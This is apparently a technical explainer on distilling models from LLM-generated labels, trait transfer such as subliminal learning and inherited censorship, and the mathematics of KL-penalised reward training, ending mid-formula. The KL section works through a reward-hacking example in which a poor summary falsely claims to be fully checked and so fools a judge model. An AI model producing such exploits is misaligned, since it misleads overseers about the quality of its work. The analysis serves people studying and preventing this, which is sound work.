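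Labels made by people can contain errors too. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* examines the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence. Successive corrections to the test labels raised frontier models' scores by ten points, presumably because the models had often been right where the labels were wrong. The study then used a frontier model to relabel SemCor, the standard training corpus, and retrained three older systems on the new labels without changing anything else. Their scores rose by several points on test sets that the model had not relabelled.

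### Students that beat their teachers

Two studies from 2023 trained T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model, on labels from a much larger model and found that the student outperformed its teacher. *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (Zhao, 2023) used OpenAI's Codex to parse sentences into grammatical trees. *Multistage Collaborative Knowledge Distillation from a Large Language Model* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 Turbo and added two tasks in which the model tags each word of a request, such as the destination in a question about flights. The scores below are F1 against gold labels, with 50 gold examples available for the teacher's prompt.

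| Study | Task | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao | Parsing news text | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Zhao | Parsing biomedical text | 62.3 | 65.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Parsing news text | 69.1 | 71.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Parsing biomedical text | 60.0 | 63.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Tagging flight queries | 84.6 | 89.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Tagging voice commands | 87.9 | 89.3 |

Zhao found that the student fitted the teacher's better labels sooner than its worse ones. The proposed explanation is that the teacher's errors were inconsistent, so learning one wrong label did not help the student predict the next.

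An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this. They took 100 good labels and 100 bad ones, all of which the student had reproduced perfectly, and trained a new student without them. The new student's output was close to the teacher's on the texts with good labels, but not on those with bad labels. The good labels could therefore be inferred from patterns in the rest of the data, but the bad ones could not, so the original student must have memorised them individually. In their news-parsing experiments, the student needed at least about 2,000 labels to become more accurate than the teacher.

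They then used the better students as teachers. A student repeats its training labels almost exactly, so having it relabel the same texts would change little. They therefore split the texts into two halves, trained one student on each, and had each student label the half it had not seen. After three stages of training, the F1 score on biomedical text reached 67.5, compared with 63.8 for a student trained directly on GPT-3.5's labels.

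A student can also be too small to outperform its teacher. A T5-base teacher trained on 500 gold examples scored 74.2 on news parsing. A 60-million-parameter student scored 73.1, while a student the same size as the teacher scored 79.2.

These results may not carry over to current teachers. GPT-3.5 and Codex had to produce an unfamiliar output format from at most 50 examples, while the student could train on thousands. A stronger model makes fewer slips of this kind, so a larger share of its remaining errors may be systematic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this indirectly by finding that more accurate models are more likely to make the same errors as each other.

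### A chess student that did not improve on its teacher

Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to describe a chess player's style in a given game. The teacher, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, wrote five descriptions for each player it was shown. A program checked these against measured facts about the game and flagged five kinds of false claim, such as a sacrifice that never happened or a queen trade when both queens stayed on the board.

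The program found false claims in 4.7% of the teacher's descriptions. The student's rate was 4.7% after 65 minutes of training and 4.5% after a full pass through 3.02 million sets of five descriptions. By then the student matched the teacher's claims more closely than a second sample from the teacher did. Badanin attributes this to the student always producing its most probable text, which removes the random variation between the teacher's samples.

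In the product-review example, taking the most probable label also removed the errors. Here the error rate hardly changed, which suggests that most of the false claims were systematic. The similar rates alone don't prove this, because the student and teacher could have made their mistakes in different games.

Badanin retrained the student on the 80% of sets in which the program had found nothing wrong. One bad description excluded its whole set of five. This "clean" version made false claims in only 0.5% of its descriptions. The filter could remove systematic errors because it checked the descriptions against the game itself, while a filter based on the teacher's confidence would have depended on the teacher's own judgement.

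Badanin used the same program to filter the data and to measure the result, so the 0.5% covers only the five kinds of claim that the program could check. A second teacher, a 70-billion-parameter model called Apertus, made a flagged claim in about 16.5% of its descriptions, and students trained on both teachers' labels did so in 14–19% of theirs. Supplementing Gemma's labels with only the Apertus sets that passed the check did not measurably improve how well the student's claims matched the games, because Apertus also invented events that the program could not detect.

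### Choosing examples by confidence and uncertainty

Most tasks have no game record to check against. In *Learning with Less*, Li, Nag and colleagues (2024) instead train on examples where the teacher is confident and the student is uncertain. The teacher's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen label. The student's uncertainty is the entropy of its probabilities over the possible labels. With two labels, the entropy is 0.69 when the student gives each a probability of one half, and 0.06 when it gives them 0.99 and 0.01. At each training step, the method compares confidence and uncertainty with thresholds based on their running averages, both overall and for each class. Only examples that pass both thresholds count towards the loss.

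The teacher was a LLaMA model and the student was RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model. On sentences from medical abstracts, the student's accuracy was 73.5% with selection and 69.0% without, compared with 67.1% for the teacher. Selection kept only 3.7% of the student's training examples. On four other datasets, selection raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 points. The teacher still had to label every example, so selection reduces training time but not the amount of labelling.

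Confidence doesn't reliably reveal systematic errors. If the teacher mislabels a sarcastic review with high confidence and the student has low confidence on it, the review passes both thresholds and the student trains on the wrong label.

### Using several teachers

Another option is to keep a label only when two teachers agree on it. How well this works depends on how often both are wrong about the same item. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula

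P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Teachers with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong on 0.5% of items if their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.3 the figure is about 2.5%, and if the better teacher's errors are all shared it is 5%.

Choosing teachers from different families helps only a little, as Ding's comparison of GPT and Claude models suggested. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims and read their judgements from their internal activations. By one method, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share was slightly higher across families than within them.

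Adding more teachers doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that k models are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ = 0.391, nine models are worth 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have predicted fewer than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On two other datasets the best single model beat the vote, by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

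The sentence task is partly a matter of opinion, and Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on a multiple-choice legal benchmark. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905.

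Shared errors can also come from the instructions. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) gave Llama and Gemma models the same documents and codebook, which defines the categories, and found that many of their errors fell on the same documents. The models also shared prompts and reference labels, so any of these could be the cause. Before adding a second teacher, a developer can read a sample of the shared errors to see whether a clearer definition would fix them.

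### Adding gold labels

Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, tested whether adding a smaller number of gold labels improves a large silver set. The task was to decide whether a tweet reports a concrete cyber threat. They had 1,497 gold labels from pairs of experts and 11,451 silver labels from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained four small models on each set and on both together, then scored them on 400 other tweets with gold labels.

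| Student | Gold only (F1) | Silver only (F1) | Both (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-BERT | 0.954 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| CySecBERT | 0.951 | 0.933 | 0.936 |
| SecRoBERTa | 0.935 | 0.924 | 0.939 |
| SecureBERT 2.0 | 0.947 | 0.926 | 0.945 |

Three of the four students performed worse when trained on the silver and gold labels together than on the gold labels alone. Gold labels made up only 12% of the combined set, so the teacher's labeling patterns outweighed the experts' decisions wherever the two conflicted. A developer could give the gold examples more weight or train on them last.

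The number of labels mattered less than their source. CTI-BERT scored 0.924 when trained on a silver set the same size as the gold one, and nearly eight times as many silver labels raised the score by less than 0.01. The comparison probably favors the gold labels slightly, because Kurniawan and colleagues took the 103 tweets the experts disagreed on out of both the gold training data and the test set. Still, a developer who already has 1,500 gold labels for a simple task should test a model trained on those alone before buying silver ones.

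### Using gold labels to filter silver data

Gold labels can also train a filter for the teachers' answers. *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit* (Feng, 2026) has 353 examples with gold labels and 3,977 with weak or silver labels, all about restaurants. In some, a model must use the supplied evidence to mark a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. In the others, it must decide whether the evidence is good enough to answer a question, and abstain if it isn't.

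Three teachers responded to every example. Feng used the gold examples to fit a logistic regression that estimates how likely a teacher's decision is to be correct, then dropped responses with an estimate below 0.41. If all three fell below that, Feng kept the one with the highest estimate. One version weighted the remaining responses equally, and another gave more weight to those with higher estimates. The student had 64 million parameters. The results below are averages over three training runs, tested on 267 gold examples. The last column shows how often the student gave a verdict or an answer when it should have held back.

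| Training data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Failed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The examples' own labels | 0.588 | 0.586 | 0.434 |
| All teacher responses | 0.468 | 0.345 | 0.632 |
| Filtered responses | 0.660 | 0.530 | 0.135 |
| Filtered and weighted responses | 0.634 | 0.477 | 0.135 |

In the experiment, filtering greatly changed the student's decisions, but there was no sign that weighting improved on filtering alone. The results also show that accuracy can hide a loss of ability. With weighting, the student recognised 3% of supported claims, down from 79% when it trained on all responses. In two of the three runs it marked every claim as lacking enough information, which is the correct answer for more than half of the test claims. It never recognised a refuted claim, but neither did the student trained on all responses, so filtering did not cause that failure. The decision threshold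 may explain part of the result, because in those two runs the student's highest probabilities for a verdict were 0.542 and 0.545, just under the required 0.55.

Feng could not establish whether filtering made the student's explanations more faithful to the evidence. Reviewers checked 20 verdicts or answers from each version. The evidence supported one from the version without filtering and none from the version with filtering and weighting, but the samples were small and came from different examples. Feng also could not determine how many wrong labels the filter removed from the silver data, because that data had no gold labels to test the filter against and the records do not fully show where its original labels came from.

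## What else does a student take from its teacher?

Because SFT fits all of the teacher's text, a student trained on ticket summaries also learns how long they are, how specific they are and which subjects they leave out. Checking the labels for errors will not reveal most of these habits.

### Style without substance

Early models trained to imitate ChatGPT mostly learned its style. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that training open models on ChatGPT's answers improved their style, persona and ability to follow instructions, but the models still fell short on factuality, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers who compared their answers with ChatGPT's had trouble noticing these weaknesses.

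Distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, has improved smaller models at mathematics and code. According to *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 samples and reported results comparable to GPT-4o and o1-mini on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 distilled examples. Its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 84.6% on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 33.8% to 41.9% on the Diamond subset of GPQA. It stayed at 16.7% on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition.

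One reason for the change is that the newer training text includes worked solutions, which made a large difference in the GSM8K comparison described earlier. Another is probably that the base models had improved. But worked solutions contain few facts about the world, so the 2023 warning about factuality may well still hold.

### Better summaries and invented details

In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained a 600-million-parameter Qwen model to turn a news article into a summary and five labels, such as sentiment and urgency. The main teacher, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, supplied the outputs for 401 training articles. Three judge models from other families then graded the results on 93 new articles. They checked each summary against the full article using eight yes-or-no questions, including whether it was faithful and whether it gave a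 specific takeaway. The study had no human gold labels, so the judges' majority vote served as the reference for the five labels.

Chaganti also tested whether it mattered that the teacher was a reasoning model by running the same training articles through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is the same size but does not reason before answering. A commercial service trained another student using a 120-billion-parameter teacher and extra synthetic data.

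| Model | Summary checks passed | Label accuracy | Faithful on short articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 56.3% | 47.9% | 64% |
| Reasoning teacher | 88.6% | 67.7% | Not reported |
| Its students (three runs) | 75.1% | 55.3% | 55% |
| Non-reasoning teacher | 68.8% | 67.8% | 95% |
| Its students (three runs) | 56.9% | 57.8% | 74% |
| Commercial service's student | 71.0% | 66.3% | 36% |

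The reasoning teacher's students closed 58% of the gap to the teacher on summaries ((75.1 − 56.3) / (88.6 − 56.3)) and about 37% on labels. They took about 0.8 seconds per article, compared with 39 for the teacher. The gain on labels is less impressive than it looks, because the untrained model reached 58.5% with two or three examples in its prompt. The gain also varied greatly between runs, with accuracy on the "tone" label ranging from 12% to 58% depending only on the random seed.

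The non-reasoning teacher's students wrote summaries no better than the untrained model's, although their teacher scored 12 points higher than the untrained model. The check for a specific takeaway explains much of this. The untrained model passed it on 38% of articles, the reasoning teacher's students on 69%, and the non-reasoning teacher's students on 17%. Llama's summaries tended to be vague, and its students became vaguer after training.

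Chaganti attributes the difference to the teacher's reasoning, but all the students trained only on final outputs, not on the reasoning itself. The reasoning teacher's summaries were more specific, and a non-reasoning model that wrote equally specific ones might have been as good a teacher. The two teachers also differ in their earlier fine-tuning, so comparing this one pair cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

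The same specificity may have caused the fabrication. On long articles, the reasoning teacher's students were faithful more often than the untrained model, 79% to 72%. On articles of at most 1,200 characters, they were faithful less often than the untrained model, and one student described a presidency as an "Obama-style conflict" that the article never mentioned. The teacher kept to the source in that case, and it was faithful on 96% of all 93 articles. The students had apparently learned to include specific claims in a summary, but not to leave them out when the article had none. Only 22 test articles were that short, and the scores shifted with the grading set-up, so Chaganti treats the result as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size. A developer can test for the same problem by including very short inputs in the gold set.

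### Subliminal learning

A teacher can pass some traits to its student through data that appears unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning.

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short number sequences, and a filter discards any answer that contains anything but numbers.
3. A student that starts from the same base model trains on the sequences without seeing the system prompt.
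4. Researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, ran this experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as both teacher and student. After training on 25,800 sequences, the student named the cat in 3% of its answers with full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, and in 87% with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank, which limits how many independent directions it can have, was 1.

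A shared starting point matters because of how gradients work. Suppose teacher and student both start with parameters θ₀, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount d. Its outputs on some input then change by about Jd, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters at θ₀. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters move by

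s = η · JᵀJd,

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two movements is

s · d = η · ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves towards the teacher's parameters, or at least not away from them, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives differ from J, so the overlap is no longer a square and can be negative.

This argument covers only a single step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee the overlap will last. In an experiment with small networks, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found that the overlap stayed positive, though noisy, throughout training. The student learned only from outputs that the task does not use, yet it reached 75.2% accuracy on the task when it started with the teacher's weights. With different starting weights it reached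 9.5%, close to the 8.4% of a network that had no distillation.

Language models show a weaker version of this rule. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small Pythia models on number sequences and compared each student with control students whose teacher had no favourite animal. The table shows how often a student gave its teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control did, and the typical gain in those cases.

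| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |

The last row is the closest to ordinary distillation, since a large teacher and a small student cannot share initial weights. Subliminal learning from numbers should therefore be a minor concern when the student is much smaller than the teacher. It should be a larger concern when a developer fine-tunes a model and then trains another copy of the same base model on its outputs. On-policy distillation may be an exception, because sharing initial weights gave no consistent advantage when Tang and colleagues used it.

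Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it peaked at middle LoRA ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. At rank 32, a student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it.

Feng and colleagues dispute the title's claim. The peak appeared because the earlier study used one learning rate for every rank, and low ranks need a larger one. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. Full fine-tuning on 500,000 sequences also transferred it strongly. There is now good evidence that the effect is not confined to LoRA, but the larger datasets do not overturn the separate finding that it depends on prompts.

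Feng and colleagues also found that holding the student near its starting point strengthened transfer. One test used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and has a coefficient β that acts as the weight of a KL penalty. They selected pairs in which a system prompt about loving owls would favour the preferred answer. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the student's preference for owls, while at 0.02 the student barely acquired one. The reference model was the student before this training, so staying close to a model without the trait did not stop the student from acquiring it. They propose that a fondness for owls is a simple change to the model, and that constraints on training favour simple changes. They cite other work in which a KL penalty kept the effects of harmful training from spreading to new subjects, so the owl result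 may not extend to more complex traits.

### Political censorship

A company that distils from a Chinese model may worry about inheriting its censorship. CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds distilled models for financial firms, tested this in July 2026. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) paired questions that are sensitive in China with similar questions about other countries. For example, it paired Tiananmen with the Gwangju uprising in South Korea. Four judge models scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

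The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45.45 points higher on the Chinese questions than on the matched ones across 76 pairs of political questions. CTGT then trained GPT-OSS-120B, an American open model, on DeepSeek's financial reasoning. The student's gap was 0.43 points before training and −1.39 after, and CTGT found no statistically significant change.

The finding comes from a company with a commercial interest in distillation, although the company has released the models, data and evaluation code. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that the study covers only one pair of models and does not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. The student was also far larger than the models most developers would distil into.

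DeepSeek's own distilled models show the same pattern. Naseh and colleagues asked six of them 10,030 questions that R1 refuses or answers with stock political phrases, and the distilled models did so on only 0.15% to 0.30%. But a few examples are enough to transfer the behaviour when they cover the subject directly. When the researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to their 1,000 reasoning examples, the student gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the change.

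Censorship can also spread through general data that hardly mentions China. Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on a Qwen model's answers to 20,000 varied prompts. A classifier flagged only four of these examples as sensitive in China. When trained without those four, the student still denied about 35% of the documented facts in a set of questions about Chinese politics, compared with 1% before training and 44% for the teacher. Subliminal learning is an unlikely cause because the two models come from different families. Early follow-up work suggests that answers about politics in general may be responsible.

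Differences in the training data and the student model may explain the contradiction with CTGT's result. A model's answers to financial calculations reveal little about how it handles politics, while its answers to 20,000 general prompts can reveal much more. GPT-OSS-120B had also already been trained for chat and had its own way of answering political questions, whereas the Llama base model had to learn one from Qwen. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

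Replacing the relevant answers works better than deleting them. When Conmy added 660 prompts about China with answers from a more honest model, the Llama student's denial rate fell to about 5%. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports the same pattern for a different behaviour. A Gemini model trained on another Gemini model's answers sometimes expressed doubt that the year was really 2026. Removing the 734 of 10,000 prompts whose answers mentioned a date made almost no difference, but keeping those prompts and using other models' answers to them eliminated the doubt. If examples are missing, the student apparently infers the behaviour from the rest of the teacher's text, so the training data needs to include examples of the behaviour the developer wants.

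### Does a stronger teacher make a better student?

A stronger teacher improves the student up to a point, but beyond that it can make the student worse. This is called the capacity gap. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) measured it by training models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The students learned from teachers' token probabilities during pretraining, so the results apply only indirectly to SFT on silver labels.

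For ordinary pretraining, they model the loss on new text as

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that no model could avoid, and the other symbols are constants fitted to experiments (this β is not the KL coefficient). A distilled student's loss depends on its own N and D and on its teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data matter only through that loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time can be as useful as a large one trained briefly.

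As the teacher improved, the KL divergence between teacher and student kept growing, because the teacher's distribution became harder for the student to match. Past some point, this outweighed the benefit of better targets. Busbridge and colleagues therefore describe the gap as a difference in learning capacity, not just in size. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed a simpler rule, based on GPT-2 and Pythia models, that the best teacher is about 2.5 times the student's size.

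They also found that distillation beats ordinary pretraining if the teacher already exists or will serve several students, and if the student's training budget stays below a limit that rises with the student's size. With enough data or computing power, ordinary training does at least as well. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) similarly reports that when students trained on many tokens, teachers of the same size as the student worked better than larger ones.

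A strong teacher's written reasoning can be too hard for a small student to imitate. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long reasoning or from larger teachers. These models learned more from a mixture of long and short reasoning, or of text from larger and smaller teachers, than from either kind alone.

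Later evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that weaker teachers are generally better. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, as OpenThoughts had also found with science questions. DeepSeek-R1 was often a poor match for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, but a 4-billion-parameter teacher could also be a poor match for a 14-billion-parameter one. Teachers from distant model families often did worse too.

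Shorter reasoning can be harder to learn from. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two 8-billion-parameter teachers with almost identical accuracy, one of which had extra training to keep its reasoning short. Using the terser teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%, possibly because it discouraged intermediate steps that the student needed.

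A stronger teacher sometimes adds nothing. In Yu and colleagues' financial experiment, GPT-OSS-120B learned as much from answers it had corrected itself, after hints about its mistakes, as from DeepSeek's. A capacity gap is less of a concern for bare classification labels, because a one-word label has no long derivation for the student to imitate. The student must still be able to learn the distinctions between labels, but a more accurate teacher gives it fewer wrong answers to copy.

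## How does a KL penalty hold reward training near the reference model?

The penalty reduces the reward for an answer when the policy makes it more probable than the reference model does. Raising an answer's probability is therefore worthwhile only if its reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty. The coefficient β controls how strong the penalty is, and the best possible policy for any β has an exact formula.

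### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability for answer y, ρ(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the proxy reward. Training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π||ρ),

averaged over the prompts. The first term is the expected reward. Writing out the KL divergence turns this into

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ) ].

If the policy has doubled an answer's probability relative to the reference model, the penalty lowers the answer's reward by β · ln 2, or about 0.69β. Halving the probability raises the reward by the same amount.

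Without the penalty, the best policy would give all its probability to the highest-scoring answer, or share it among answers tied for the highest score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the reward were perfect and the policy could explore every answer.

With the penalty, the optimum follows in four steps, which Lambert sets out in more detail.

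1. Take −β outside the sum: J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · [ ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ) − r(y)/β ].
2. Define a new distribution, π\*(y) = ρ(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) · exp( r(y)/β ). Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.
3. Take logarithms: ln π\*(y) = ln ρ(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z. The bracket in step 1 therefore equals ln( π(y) / π\*(y) ) − ln Z.
4. Substitute this into step 1: J(π) = −β · KL(π||π\*) + β · ln Z.

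Z does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when KL(π||π\*) is zero, which means π = π\*. The best policy's probabilities are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1. Lambert calls this the "reward-tilted reference".

Step 4 also means that reward training with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL, with π\* as the target. Unlike in SFT, there are no samples from the target to train on, but the policy can still move towards it because the update needs only the policy's own answers, their rewards and their probabilities under the reference model.

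*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a second derivation, using a Lagrange multiplier, that makes the balance easier to see. At the optimum, reward minus deduction is the same for every answer. If this difference were larger for one answer than for another, moving some probability to that answer would raise the objective.

### An example with three answers

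Suppose the ticket model can write three summaries of a ticket, and a large model scores them. The ordinary summary scores 0 and a better one scores 1. The third is poor but ends by claiming that every detail has been checked, and because of that claim the large model mistakenly gives it 3. The table shows the optimum for three values of β.

| | Ordinary | Better | Exploit | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
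|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 3 | | |
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 4 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 2.37 |

For β = 1, the three multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e³ ≈ 20.1. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00, which add up to Z ≈ 2.38. Dividing each product by Z gives the row in the table. The penalty subtracts ln(0.42/0.05) ≈ 2.13 from the exploit's reward of 3, leaving 0.87. The better summary's reward falls from 1 to 0.87, and the ordinary summary's rises from 0 to 0.87 because that summary has become less probable.

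The objective at this optimum is also 0.87. A policy identical to the reference model would score 0.40. One that always wrote the exploit would score about 0, because its KL divergence, ln 20 ≈ 3.00, would cancel the reward.

As β falls, an answer gains probability only while its reward is above the policy's average. The better summary's probability therefore peaks at 0.31 when β is about 1.5, where the average reward reaches the summary's own reward of 1. At lower values of β, the better summary loses probability to the exploit.

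The values of β at which the ranking changes are easy to calculate. According to GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, two answers are equally probable at the optimum when

β = (difference in reward) / (difference in log reference probability).

For the exploit and the ordinary summary, this is 3 / ln(0.70/0.05) ≈ 1.14. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer had a reward of 0.75 and another had a reward of 1 but a lower reference probability. By the formula, the policy's preference should switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

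The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all the rewards and β by ten leaves the optimum unchanged, as does adding a constant to every reward. The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, so it doesn't show whether the penalty stops exploits in practice. The next section discusses that question.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues observe that the formula for π\* has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the strength of the evidence for each answer, and π\* is the posterior.

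Subtracting 3 from each reward in the example makes the highest reward 0 and turns the evidence into ordinary probabilities. With β = 1, the three values of exp(reward/β) become 0.05, 0.14 and 1. If an inspector approves each type of summary from the reference model with these probabilities, about 12% of all summaries pass, and 42% of those are exploits, as in the table.

This is the same formula as for a filter on silver labels, with the reference model replacing the teacher. A developer could in principle draw answers from the reference model, filter them this way and get samples from π\* without any reward training. But when β is small, almost no answers pass the filter, so this takes a lot of computation. Reward training does the extra computation once and produces a model that generates such answers directly.

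In this reading, β expresses how much weight the reward deserves as evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), on the risks of systems trained to predict, likewise describes a strong penalty as a modest update and a very weak one as near-certainty about the reward. A developer who distrusts the judge should therefore choose a larger β.

The Bayesian reading also separates two kinds of failure. The target π\* can be wrong, because the reward is wrong or β is badly chosen, or training can fail to reach that target. The reading is less useful for choosing β, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't explain the 2022 finding that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

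### Direct preference optimisation

DPO uses the formula in reverse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve it for the reward:

r(y) = β · ln( π\*(y) / ρ(y) ) + β · ln Z.

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when you subtract one answer's reward from another's. In the example with β = 1, the log-ratios are 2.13 for the exploit and 0.13 for the better summary. Their difference, 2, equals the difference in reward.

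Differences are all that DPO needs, because it trains on pairs of answers. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer a to answer b is

σ( r(a) − r(b) ), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ).

If two answers' rewards differ by 2, the higher-reward answer has a 0.88 probability of being preferred. DPO replaces each reward with β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for that answer and the reference model's. It then trains the policy to make the recorded preferences more probable. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as existing methods in tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

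### Rare answers

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability, so an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. If the policy gave such an answer any probability, the KL divergence would be infinite.

Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so the more practical case is an answer that is merely very unlikely. Suppose one answer has a reference probability of one in a million and another has 0.5. To become equally probable at the optimum, the rare answer needs a reward lead of

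β · ln( 0.5 / 0.000001 ) ≈ 13.1β.

The lead in reward must be about 13 with β = 1, 1.3 with β = 0.1, and 0.13 with β = 0.01. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the lead can't exceed 1, so only the last of these is possible. The same requirement applies to rare exploits and rare good ideas.

The formula also applies to a group of answers that all earn the same reward, such as a hundred wordings of one summary, using their combined probability under the reference model. A type of summary can therefore be common even when each exact wording is extremely rare.

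Sampling also makes rare answers hard to reinforce, whatever the value of β. If the policy writes 64 answers to a prompt, the chance that a one-in-a-million answer appears among them is about 1 in 16,000. Until that answer appears, its reward cannot affect training directly, although the policy may still learn to produce it from similar answers.

Some evidence suggests that reward training narrows what a model can find. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. With a fixed number of samples, more questions had a verified correct answer only before training than only after it. The trained models might still produce the missing answers in a larger sample.

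### Why reward training can collapse onto a few answers

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = ρ(a) / ρ(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β ).

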